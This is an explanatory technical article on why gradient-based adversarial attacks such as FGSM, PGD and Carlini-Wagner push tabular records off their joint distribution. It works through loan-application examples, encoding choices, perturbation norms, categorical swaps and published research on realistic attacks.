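# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks push tabular data off-distribution

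## Tabular records, their joint distribution and gradient attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, with each row holding one record, such as a loan application, a patient file or an entry in a network traffic log. Gradient-based attacks use the model's derivatives to find the change that raises its error fastest, and the standard ones come from research on images. When applied to tables, they often produce records that would almost never appear in real data.

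Suppose a loan applicant is 30, has worked for eight years, is single and rents her home. The bank's model correctly predicts that she won't repay, and an attacker wants the opposite prediction. One step of a standard attack changes her age to 25, her years in work to thirteen, and her family status to half dependant, half single and half parent. Suppose the model now approves the loan. Many applicants are 25 and many have worked for thirteen years, but an applicant with both values would have started work at twelve. No applicant could have the altered family status, because the application form has no such option.

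*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on attacks of this kind, starts with much the same example, in which a bank customer fills in false information to get past a model. The paper counts the attack as successful only if the application still looks credible to an expert, who would see at a glance that the record above is not.

### Joint distribution, support and manifold

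The joint distribution of a table is the probability of each combination of values across all columns. The marginal distribution of a column is the distribution of that column taken alone. The difference is easiest to see with categories. Here are family status and housing type at an invented bank, as shares of all applications:

| | Rents | Owns | Lives with family | All housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
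| Dependant | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Single | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Parent | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| All statuses | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The nine inner cells give the joint distribution, and the last column and last row give the marginals. If the columns were independent, multiplying the marginals 0.15 and 0.42 would give the share of applications from dependants who own a home, about 6 in 100, but the table has no such applications.

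The support is the set of records that the distribution can produce. Eight of the nine combinations belong to it. We can set a probability to zero in an invented bank, but a real table only shows that a combination has a count of zero, which is much weaker evidence that it is impossible. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of German Credit, a standard test table, with 1,000 rows and fifteen categorical columns. Even two categories per column would allow 32,768 combinations, so most of them must be missing from the table, whether or not they are possible.

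In the bank's numerical columns, applicants have a mean age of 40 and a mean time in work of 18 years, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. The correlation between the two is 0.95, where 1 would put every applicant on a straight line. On a plot, the applicants form a band about six times as long as it is wide. This band is a simple example of what researchers call a data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface that they assume the data lie on or near.

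Categories complicate that picture. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) represents a record as a pair, $x = (x^{\text{cat}}, x^{\text{num}})$, where $x^{\text{cat}}$ comes from a finite list of combinations of categories and $x^{\text{num}}$ from continuous space. The loan data is therefore more like nine separate sheets than one surface, with one sheet for each cell of the table above. One of the sheets is empty, and there is nothing between them.

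A record is off-distribution when it has zero or very low probability under the joint distribution of the clean (unattacked) data.

### How a row becomes a vector

A neural network takes numbers as input, and a gradient can be computed only with respect to inputs that vary continuously. Numerical columns are usually standardised by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The applicant's age of 30 becomes −1, and her eight years in work also become −1.

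For a categorical column the common choice is one-hot encoding, which writes the column as a block of zeros with a single one marking the category. In the order dependant, single, parent, "single" is (0, 1, 0). In the order rents, owns, lives with family, "rents" is (1, 0, 0). The whole application is then

$$x = (-1,\ -1,\ \ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ \ 1,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Four columns have become eight numbers here, and real tables expand far more. In Adult, a census table used to predict income, He and colleagues turned eight categorical columns into 98 entries, alongside only four numerical ones.

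The alternative is an integer code, such as dependant = 0, single = 1 and parent = 2. It is compact, but it puts the categories in an arbitrary order and places a dependant twice as far from a parent as from a single person. The 2024 study used one-hot blocks to avoid this problem because its attacks measure distance. Integer codes do less harm when the model uses each code only to look up a learned vector (an embedding), as in the 2025 on-manifold paper. Ballet and colleagues treated discrete columns as continuous and dropped the unordered categories, so their results don't cover family status or housing.

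Whichever encoding is used, hardly any points in the vector space correspond to a record. In the eight-number version, the last six entries must form one of nine exact patterns. If any of them changes even slightly, the vector no longer represents an applicant. The model still returns a prediction, because a network computes an output for any eight numbers.

### Three attack formulas

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, for a model with parameters $\theta$ on a record $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the record, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each entry in the record increases. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute this gradient in one backward pass.

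Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every entry with a non-zero slope moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, this is the most damaging change the budget allows. For a neural network, the method relies on the loss being roughly linear over the step.

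On the loan application, take $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and suppose the signs are (−, +, +, −, +, −, +, −). The result is

$$x' = (-1.5,\ -0.5,\ \ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ \ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5).$$

Converted back, the perturbed record describes the 25-year-old with thirteen years in work and a value of 0.5 for every family status. The housing columns are worse, with 0.5 for tenant, 0.5 for owner and −0.5 for living with family.

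The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, and it means nothing until one says how to measure a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three measures in wide use, $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, all from the family of $\ell_p$ norms; $\ell_1$ belongs to the same family. Two changes to the loan application show how they differ:

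| Norm | What it measures | Age down 0.5, years in work up 0.5 | Single becomes parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of entries changed | 2 | 2 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 2 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.5 | 1 |

FGSM works under $\ell_\infty$, where a budget of 0.5 allows half a change of category but never a whole one. None of the four norms measures direction. Lowering both age and years in work by 0.5 moves the applicant along the band of real people, yet under each norm this move is the same size as the move across the band.

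The $\ell_\infty$ budget made sense for images, where it began. Goodfellow and colleagues based it on the sensor's precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Tabular data has no such threshold, so there is less to guide the choice of $\varepsilon$. The 2024 study set it at 0.3. The 2025 on-manifold paper set it at 0.5 and described this as 50% of each column's range, but its numerical columns are standardised, so for them 0.5 is half a standard deviation.

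Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the gradient taken afresh at each point,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the attack back to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the allowed set. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each entry to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The projection enforces only the budget, so the resulting record may still be unrealistic.

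The third attack turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the error. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer they want:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The function $f$ compares the model's raw scores $Z$. For a target class $t$ it is $f(x') = \max(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa)$, which is zero or negative once the target's score at least equals every other score. The constant $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target's score should exceed the others. The smallest value of $c$ that still produces a successful attack is found by search, so that neither term dominates the other. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Real pixels are also whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the paper describes this requirement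 as "not captured in our formulation", so the attack solves the continuous problem and rounds at the end. Rounding barely changes a pixel, but it can substantially change a categorical value such as family status.

None of the three formulas includes a term for the probability of the attacked record, $p(x+\delta)$, where $p$ is the joint distribution. The loss can't replace this term, because a classifier estimates how likely a label is given the record, which carries no information about how common the record is. The budget can't either, because it only limits how far the attacked record is from the original, without comparing it to any other record.

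The omission is plainest in the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their paper:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ appears only outside the brackets, where it supplies the starting records. Inside the brackets, where the attack happens, the only limit is $S$. The paper leaves the choice of $S$ open and, for images, chooses it to capture which images people see as similar. A different set could be chosen to suit a table.

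Ballet and colleagues added the condition $x + \delta \in A$, where $A$ is the set of valid and coherent records. In their experiments, though, they enforced it by clipping each column to its own minimum and maximum. Because this checks each column separately, it allows implausible combinations, such as a 25-year-old with thirteen years of work experience.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, described classifiers as working well on naturally occurring data but failing at points with low probability under the data distribution. They saw adversarial examples as a way to expose that failure, so they didn't consider an unlikely input a defect.

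### Impossible, rule-breaking and rare records

"Unrealistic" covers at least three different faults in this literature, and much of the disagreement about realistic attacks comes from running them together.

An impossible record lies outside the support, so collecting more data would never turn one up. Examples are a record with the half-and-half family status and, at the invented bank, a record of a dependant who owns a home.

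A rule-breaking record violates a constraint that someone has written down for the table. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, sorts these constraints into limits on which columns may change, limits on types and ranges, and relations between columns. The review calls a record feasible if it obeys the known rules, and plausible if it fits the expected distribution of the data.

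A record that breaks a rule is not always impossible. One of the review's example rules is an identity, that total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, and it always holds barring a clerical error. Another, that a loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income, is a policy that a branch manager could presumably waive. The waived loans would then be in the bank's own records and have nonzero probability, even though they break the rule. A record can also be impossible without breaking any rule. The invented bank has no rule against dependants who own homes, so a record of one counts as feasible even though it is impossible.

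Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a one-hot block as invalid if it holds a value other than 0 or 1, has more than one active entry, or has none. They concede that an all-zero block can be legitimate when a feature is missing from the input, but they reject it because an attack method cannot distinguish that case from an invalid block. Validity rules can therefore vary in quality. *CaFA* (2025), an attack system that mines its rules automatically from the data, scores them for soundness and completeness, roughly whether they let genuine records through and whether they keep the others out.

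The third fault is rarity. A 50-year-old applicant may have only eighteen years in work because she spent much of her twenties and thirties raising children. Her record breaks no rule, but if age and years in work follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, only about one 50-year-old in 850 has worked that little. An attack that produced her record would have gone off-distribution, but a bank that refused to consider such a record would be refusing a real customer.

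He and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their 2024 list of properties. "Deviation" is distance from the data, which they compute with the Mahalanobis distance. This distance is larger for changes that don't fit the variances and correlations of the data. "Feasibility" concerns absurd single values, such as an age of 200. "Feature interdependency" concerns columns that have to agree, such as age and age group. They measured deviation numerically and judged feasibility and feature interdependency by looking at examples.

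The attacked loan application has all three faults, and fixing one can leave the others. If the family status is set back to "single" and the housing to "rents", the categories no longer make the record impossible, but it would still break a bank rule that nobody's working life starts before 14. Raising the age from 25 to 27 as well makes the record feasible. It is still unlikely, because fewer than one in a hundred 27-year-olds at this bank has worked for thirteen years.

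## How a gradient step breaks the relations between numerical columns

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack all follow a gradient of the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ points toward more common records, but the attack formulas don't include $p$, so nothing in them returns an attack to the data distribution once it leaves. *PermuteAttack* (2020), which presents a method for attacking credit scorecards without looking inside the model, warned early on that small gradient-guided changes could alter the distribution of tabular data.

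### Along the band and across it

The bank's two numerical columns are enough to show the problem. If age and years in work follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, then after standardising

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D^2(x) + \text{constant},\qquad D^2(x) = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x,\qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\rho = 0.95$ is the correlation and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the average applicant. The data has a variance of $1+\rho = 1.95$ along the band, in the direction (1, 1), and only $1-\rho = 0.05$ across it, in the direction (1, −1). To get $D^2$, we take the squared length of a move in each of these directions and divide by the variance there.

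Start from the average applicant, who is 40 and has worked for 18 years, and move each column by $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

| Move | New record | Euclidean length | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.5, +0.5) | age 45, 23 years in work | 0.71 | $2\varepsilon^2/(1+\rho) \approx 0.26$ |
| (+0.5, −0.5) | age 45, 13 years in work | 0.71 | $2\varepsilon^2/(1-\rho) = 10$ |

In a two-column distribution of this kind, 95% of clean records have a $D^2$ below 5.99. Only the second move produces a record above that threshold, and about one clean applicant in 150 lies as far out. Yet each value in that record is ordinary on its own. About 62% of applicants are further from the average age than a 45-year-old is, and about 62% are further from the average time in work than someone with thirteen years. The unusual part is the gap between the two columns, which is roughly the age at which someone started work. At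 this bank the gap averages 22 years, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The first move keeps it at 22, while the second raises it to 32.

The result carries over to applicants who aren't at the average, as most aren't. If an attacker applied the second move to every applicant, about 82% of the new records would exceed the threshold. With the first move, about 7% would, barely more than the 5% of clean records that already exceed it.

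He et al. (2025) set their outlier test at the same 95% level, but they apply it to a neural network's compressed version of each record, and their printed formula compares the unsquared distance with the chi-squared threshold. With our two columns, that formula would not flag the second move, because its distance of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, is below the threshold.

The gradient of the log-density, $-\Sigma^{-1}x$, is zero at the average applicant, so an attacker who checked it there would not learn which moves leave the band where the data lie. After the second move it is (−10, +10), which points strongly back toward the band, but PGD does not use it to choose the next step.

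Real loan tables have many related columns. In *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give the example of age, number of children and family status in the Home Credit table. If an attack changed an 18-year-old from a child into a parent, the altered record would stand out to an expert or an anomaly detector. Their attack therefore adds a penalty based on Mahalanobis distance.

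### Why the gradient points across the data

None of this would matter much if the loss gradient usually ran along the band. Logistic regression shows why it need not. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $L = \log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_x L = -y\,s\,\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = -y\,s\,x, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\,\theta\cdot x}}.$$

For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which always lies along $\theta$. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which lies along the record, so it changes $\theta$ only by adding multiples of training records. If some direction $v$ has $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training record $x_i$, training never changes $v\cdot\theta$.

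Suppose the bank stores age twice, in years and in months. After standardising, the two columns are identical, so every training step changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and training lowers both by 0.2, they end at 0.1 and −0.3. On real applicants, only the sum of the weights, −0.2, affects the prediction, and that sum may be exactly right. But because the weights have opposite signs, an attacker who wants a higher score raises age in years and lowers age in months. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a 40-year-old's age becomes 45 in the years column and the equivalent of 35 years in the months column.

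The leftover difference of 0.4 comes entirely from the random start. If both weights had started at zero, they would have stayed equal. This fix is harder to apply to neural networks, because they normally start from random weights.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of the argument for networks. They take $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The training data lies in a flat subspace, leaving $\ell$ directions in which it never varies. Gradient descent trains the first layer from standard random weights, while the output weights stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. At any record $x_0$ in the data's subspace, the part of the output's gradient that points straight out of the subspace then has length at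 least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, where $k$ is the number of neurons active on that record. The reason is the same as for logistic regression: the weights in those $\ell$ directions never move.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a successful attack, but a second theorem shows how to construct a change perpendicular to all the data that flips the prediction with high probability. If the fractions of active neurons and unused directions are constant, the change's length is at most proportional to the size of the network's output.

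These theorems guarantee little for tables with few redundant columns. With three, the first guarantees its bound with a probability of only 17%, and reaching 95% takes 48. The second requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which is about 3,700 redundant directions for a network with ten hidden neurons. The widest of the six tables that He and colleagues attacked in 2025 has 86 columns. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The frozen weights do not depend on it, and a single duplicated column is enough to produce them.

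In their experiments, they reduced handwritten digits to 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them, and attacked the networks with PGD. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to that subspace. We would expect this if the unrestricted attacks had been exploiting weights left over from initialization.

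Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, also helps because it multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. But this can be slow. For example, if $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, 37% of the leftover weight remains after 10,000 steps.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect comes from large starting weights and from stopping early. They argue that once a network fits every training record, further training keeps enlarging the trained weights, so the weights that training leaves unchanged become negligible by comparison. This is correct in the limit, but the limit may be irrelevant in practice. As Melamed and colleagues note, the training gradient fades exponentially as the network's output grows,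 so training effectively stops before reaching that limit. The objection also assumes that the model can fit every record. Nearly identical loan applicants sometimes have different repayment outcomes, and a small model may never fit them all. In that case the trained weights settle at finite values, and the unchanged weights do not become negligible.

Haldar, Xing and Song have a different explanation, which still holds after full training. In their model, each cluster of records sits slightly outside the main subspace, and the network learns to use these offsets to predict the label. As redundant dimensions are added, the largest single change needed for an attack outside the subspace falls toward zero. In their simulations, adding dimensions also reduced the share of an unrestricted attack that stayed in the data's subspace. In their image tests, padding digits with a grey border was enough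 to make a network easier to attack. They didn't test the natural counterpart, a table with many redundant columns.

Age and years in work are less extreme than these cases, because the data does vary a little across the band. The model still learns slowly in that direction. Gradient descent needs a step small enough for the direction with the most variance, and that step is far too small for the direction with the least. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves, for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network on simplified data, that the number of training steps needed grows with the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller. At our bank the ratio is 1.95/0.05 = 39.

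If we approximate the loss by a quadratic, then for a pair of columns like age and years in work, a leftover weight across the band where the data lie halves about every 27 training steps, so any reasonably long training run would remove it. At a correlation of 0.999, halving it takes about 1,400 steps. Leftover weights are therefore a good explanation for duplicate and near-duplicate columns, but a weak one for age and years in work.

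A simpler explanation for such a pair is that the direction across the band may be useful for prediction. Suppose applicants who repay and applicants who don't have the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their averages differ by $\Delta$. The best weights for telling them apart are $\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. If the averages differ by equal amounts along the band and across it, the direction across it gets 39 times as much weight as the direction along it. In this case, longer training makes the gradient point more strongly across the band.

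### The effect of taking the sign

Even a gradient that respects the data can produce a step that doesn't, because FGSM and PGD discard the sizes of the slopes.

Suppose the loss rises steeply with age, and its slope for years in work is a hundred times smaller. FGSM moves the average applicant along the band if the smaller slope is positive, giving a $D^2$ of 0.26, and across the band if it is negative, giving a $D^2$ of 10. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest change to any column is the same, would give a $D^2$ between 2.5 and 2.7 for either sign. Under FGSM, the sign of a slope that barely affects the prediction therefore determines whether the new record is ordinary or an outlier.

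With more columns, a step is less likely to preserve the relations between them by chance. If five standardised columns all rise and fall together, a step can have 32 sign patterns, but only two move all five in the same direction.

For an exact relation the damage can be certain. Let total debt be the sum of mortgage debt and credit-card debt, and suppose that the two parts are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of \$10,000. The total then has a standard deviation of \$14,142, and in standardised form the identity is

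$$z_{\text{total}} = \frac{z_{\text{mortgage}} + z_{\text{card}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A gradient proportional to (2, −1, 0.71), in the order mortgage, card, total, satisfies this identity, so it lies in the data's subspace. With a largest change of 0.5 standard deviations, the two kinds of step give:

| Step | Mortgage | Card | Total in the attacked record | Total the parts require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
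| Raw gradient | +\$5,000 | −\$2,500 | +\$2,500 | +\$2,500 |
| Sign of gradient | +\$5,000 | −\$5,000 | +\$7,071 | no change |

Any other choice of signs would also break the identity. When each part moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, the total must move by 0 or $1.41\varepsilon$ to preserve the identity, but the sign step moves it by $\varepsilon$. The step can preserve the identity only if the slope for the total is zero.

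An attacker can use the raw gradient instead of its sign, as in the fast gradient value method, a variant of FGSM described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating an image by a small angle toward the gradient reliably fooled a model. Using the raw gradient preserves the debt identity only when the gradient already lies in the data's subspace, and leftover weights can prevent that.

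### Totals, ratios and other derived columns

Total debt is a derived column, computed from other columns before the data reaches the model. A gradient attack on the model's inputs changes it as if it were independent of those columns. Unless the attacker recomputes the total afterwards, as some later attacks do, it no longer matches the columns it was computed from.

Breaking an identity between columns is worse than producing an unlikely combination of age and years in work. If the identity holds for every clean record, the data has zero variance in the direction that breaks it, so any violation, however small, puts the record outside the support. The ordinary Mahalanobis formula also fails there because it requires dividing by that zero variance.

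Ratios add another difficulty because they are nonlinear. An applicant with \$20,000 of debt and an income of \$40,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.50. If an attack cuts the debt by \$5,000, raises the income by \$10,000, and adjusts the ratio by a linear approximation at the starting point, the ratio falls to 0.25. The correct ratio is 15,000/50,000, or 0.30. So even a raw gradient step that starts along the surface of valid records ends up off it, and the error grows with the size of the step.

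Credit models have many such columns, and attacks can still change them. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, tests three types of model with FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack. Its pipeline engineers and scales features before modelling, so if an engineered feature is a ratio or a total, an attack on the finished inputs can change it separately from its parts. Until recently, hardly any attacks were built to avoid this. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) surveyed earlier attacks on tabular models and found only one line of work, by Simonetto and colleagues, that supported relations between features.

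### Small moves that shift a whole population

Even when no single record looks odd, an attack can visibly change the dataset as a whole, because it tends to push many records in the same direction.

For logistic regression, the sign of $\nabla_x L$ is $-y\,\text{sign}(\theta)$, which depends on the record only through its label, so FGSM adds the same change to every applicant who won't repay. A network's gradient varies from record to record, but the second theorem of Melamed and colleagues gives a similar result under its assumptions. A single direction perpendicular to the data's subspace, reversed for the opposite prediction, can flip the prediction for every record in that subspace, and only the length of the change depends on the record.

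Suppose an attack on the bank raises every defaulter's age by one year and lowers their time in work by one year, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Measured from the average clean defaulter, with the same covariance as before, this change has a $D^2$ of 0.4. The share of records above the 95% threshold rises only from 5% to about 8%, so someone checking applications one at a time would notice little. The attack is much easier to detect in the average of 100 applications, because random differences between applicants cancel while the shared change remains. For clean defaulters, 100 times the $D^2$ of this average has a mean of 2 and exceeds 5.99 one time in twenty. For attacked defaulters, the mean is 42.

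Researchers have found shifts of this kind in images. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared clean and attacked handwritten digits using two measures of the difference between samples. The maximum mean discrepancy compares averages of many functions of the data, and the energy distance compares typical distances within and between samples. Both measures often changed strongly under attack, and the statistical test distinguished attacked digits from clean ones even in small samples.

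Researchers disagree about how reliable these tests are. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) acknowledges that later evaluations found statistical detection to fail, although its title is more favourable. The tests also need many samples. They might expose a fraud ring that submits hundreds of altered loan applications, but a bank could not use them to detect one forged application on its own.

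## Why discrete and categorical columns make the problem worse

In numerical columns, a gradient attack can stay on-distribution by chance. For example, a small step that increases age and years in work together can turn one plausible applicant into another. A categorical column has no such small steps, because there are no values between "single" and "parent".

An attacker can't compute a gradient over categories directly, which is why *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes gradient-guided attacks on such data as infeasible. But an attacker can compute gradients over the numbers that encode the categories. A network treats each number in a one-hot block as an ordinary input, and the backward pass returns a gradient for each one. Following those gradients usually produces values that don't correspond to any valid record.

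### Real one-hot blocks are corners

The family-status block has three valid values, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Plotted in three dimensions, they are the corners of a triangle. With $k$ categories, they are the corners of a simplex, the set of all lists of $k$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. The rest of the simplex consists of mixtures, such as 70% single and 30% parent, which have probability zero.

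FGSM almost never turns one valid one-hot vector into another. Switching categories means lowering one entry by 1, raising another by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged, but FGSM moves every entry with a non-zero gradient by $\varepsilon$. In a block of three or more categories, the result is therefore not a valid one-hot vector for any $\varepsilon$, unless the gradients for all the categories not involved in the switch are exactly zero. PGD has more freedom because its steps can partly cancel, but nothing in its formula steers it toward a valid one-hot vector.

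Shrinking the attack's budget doesn't fix categorical columns, because even a tiny change to a one-hot vector makes it invalid. A family status of (0.001, 0.999, 0.001) is as impossible as one of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A smaller budget does help with age and years in work, where halving the step cuts the added $D^2$ of an average applicant to a quarter, so a small enough attack barely moves the applicant off-distribution.

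The second of these blocks also sums to 1.5. Every real block sums to one, so the data never varies in the direction (1, 1, 1). Raising all three family-status entries in the eight-number loan vector and lowering all three housing entries by the same amount moves the vector perpendicular to every application. The model's weights in that direction keep their random starting values, as they did for the duplicated age column. A table with eight categorical columns, such as Adult, has seven independent directions of this kind.

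The constant sum of each one-hot block also makes it harder to measure how far an attack pushes a record off-distribution. Xu and colleagues wanted a Mahalanobis distance for tables with both numerical and categorical columns, but found that one-hot blocks make the covariance matrix impossible to invert. They kept only its largest eigenvalues, which makes the distance computable but removes the penalty on directions with no variance. As a result, the distance doesn't increase when a block's sum moves away from one. Their attack, M-Attack, avoids this problem because it writes whole categories into the final record.

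### Budgets that allow no swap or every swap

Changing a category always moves a row by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the categories mean. Turning a dependant into a parent moves it as far as turning a dependant into a single person. In an education column, going from a doctorate to a master's degree would be the same distance as going from a doctorate to no schooling. In a standardised age column, $\sqrt{2}$ corresponds to 14 years, so a distance limit that allows one change of category also allows a 26-year-old to become 40.

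The maximum-change norm behaves worse. Say the attacker rounds at the end by picking the largest entry in each block. The best a budget of $\varepsilon$ can do is lower the current category to $1-\varepsilon$ and raise another to $\varepsilon$. The category changes only if

$$\varepsilon > 1-\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon > 0.5.$$

If the attack's L∞ budget is below 0.5, rounding undoes every change it made to a category. Above 0.5, every categorical column can switch to another category at once, because the L∞ norm limits each column separately. With ten such columns, raising the budget from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the number of possible switches from zero to ten. At the budget of 0.3 that He and colleagues used in 2024, rounding would restore every original category.

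Crossing the threshold brings up another problem, which the loan application shows. Use the same gradient signs as before, but with $\varepsilon = 0.6$:

$$x' = (-1.6,\ -0.4,\ \ 0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ \ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ -0.6).$$

Housing rounds to "owns". Family status is tied between dependant and parent, because the sign step raised both by the same amount regardless of which mattered more. If the software picks the first of the tied categories, the applicant becomes a dependant who owns a home, the one combination that never occurs at this bank. If the bank had listed "parent" first, she would have become a parent who owns a home, the bank's most common combination.

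Researchers who attack categorical data mostly count changed columns instead, a version of the $\ell_0$ norm in which a swap counts once. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, call this the most intuitive limit and give the example of genetic data in which only a few nucleotides mutate. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, chose it because the other norms make little sense when columns have very different scales. Counting columns removes the jump at 0.5, since an attacker can be allowed one, two or three swaps, but it still counts every swap equally.

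### The slope toward another category

Once an attacker has settled on a budget, using the gradient to choose which swap to make can give badly wrong results, even though the gradient is the obvious guide.

Take two categories, A and B, and mix them in the proportions $1-p$ and $p$. The real records are at $p=0$ and $p=1$. Let the network's loss along the line between them be

$$L(p) = 4p(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = 4 - 8p.$$

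The slope at A is 4, so a linear estimate predicts that a full swap to B will raise the loss by 4. The actual loss is zero at both A and B, so the swap gains nothing. PGD would move from A to near $p=0.5$, where the loss peaks at 1, and stay there, at a mix of A and B that is not a valid category.

If $L$ is the usual two-class cross-entropy loss, the model is wrong whenever the loss exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), which happens here for $p$ between 0.22 and 0.78. The attack would therefore count as a success on an impossible record, even though the model classifies both possible records correctly.

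A network can have a bump like this because it is trained only on the corners, and its outputs between them are a by-product of that training. Logistic regression can't have one, since its score changes in a straight line from A to B, so its gradient ranks the possible swaps correctly. The problem therefore comes from curvature in the model, and how often it occurs depends on how much the model curves between corners.

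The slope can also understate the effect of a swap. With $L(p) = p^2$, the slope at A is zero but the swap raises the loss by 1, so an attack that ranks columns by their slopes would miss this swap.

One remedy is to average the slope along the whole line instead of measuring it only at the start. In the first example, the average of $4-8p$ from 0 to 1 is zero, which equals the gain from the swap. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws on integrated gradients, which average slopes along a path, to measure robustness without running an attack.

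### Valid categories in unlikely combinations

An attack that only writes whole categories avoids the half-categories altogether. It can still produce a record that real data would hardly ever contain.

A standard example, from Xu and colleagues, is an attacker who recodes an 18-year-old from "child" to "parent". Each value is valid on its own, but the combination is unusual. The swap changes one column and moves the record a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$ under one-hot encoding, the same distance as for a 35-year-old, for whom "parent" would be ordinary. Because the unusual combination involves a numerical column and a categorical one, a bank would miss it if it checked only the correlations among its numerical columns or only the combinations of its categories.

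Mathov and colleagues give a starker example of the same fault, a record whose year of birth is later than its year of death.

The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of records. Ten columns with five categories each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible combinations, or cells. A table of 30,162 records, the size of Adult's training set without incomplete rows, can fill at most 0.3% of them. An attacker can move a record to any of 40 other cells by changing one column. If the filled cells were scattered at random, only about one record in nine would have any filled cells among those 40.

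Real records cluster, so the odds are better than that. But landing in an empty cell doesn't by itself show that a record is unrealistic, because if records were scattered at random, nearly every *new* genuine applicant would land in one too.

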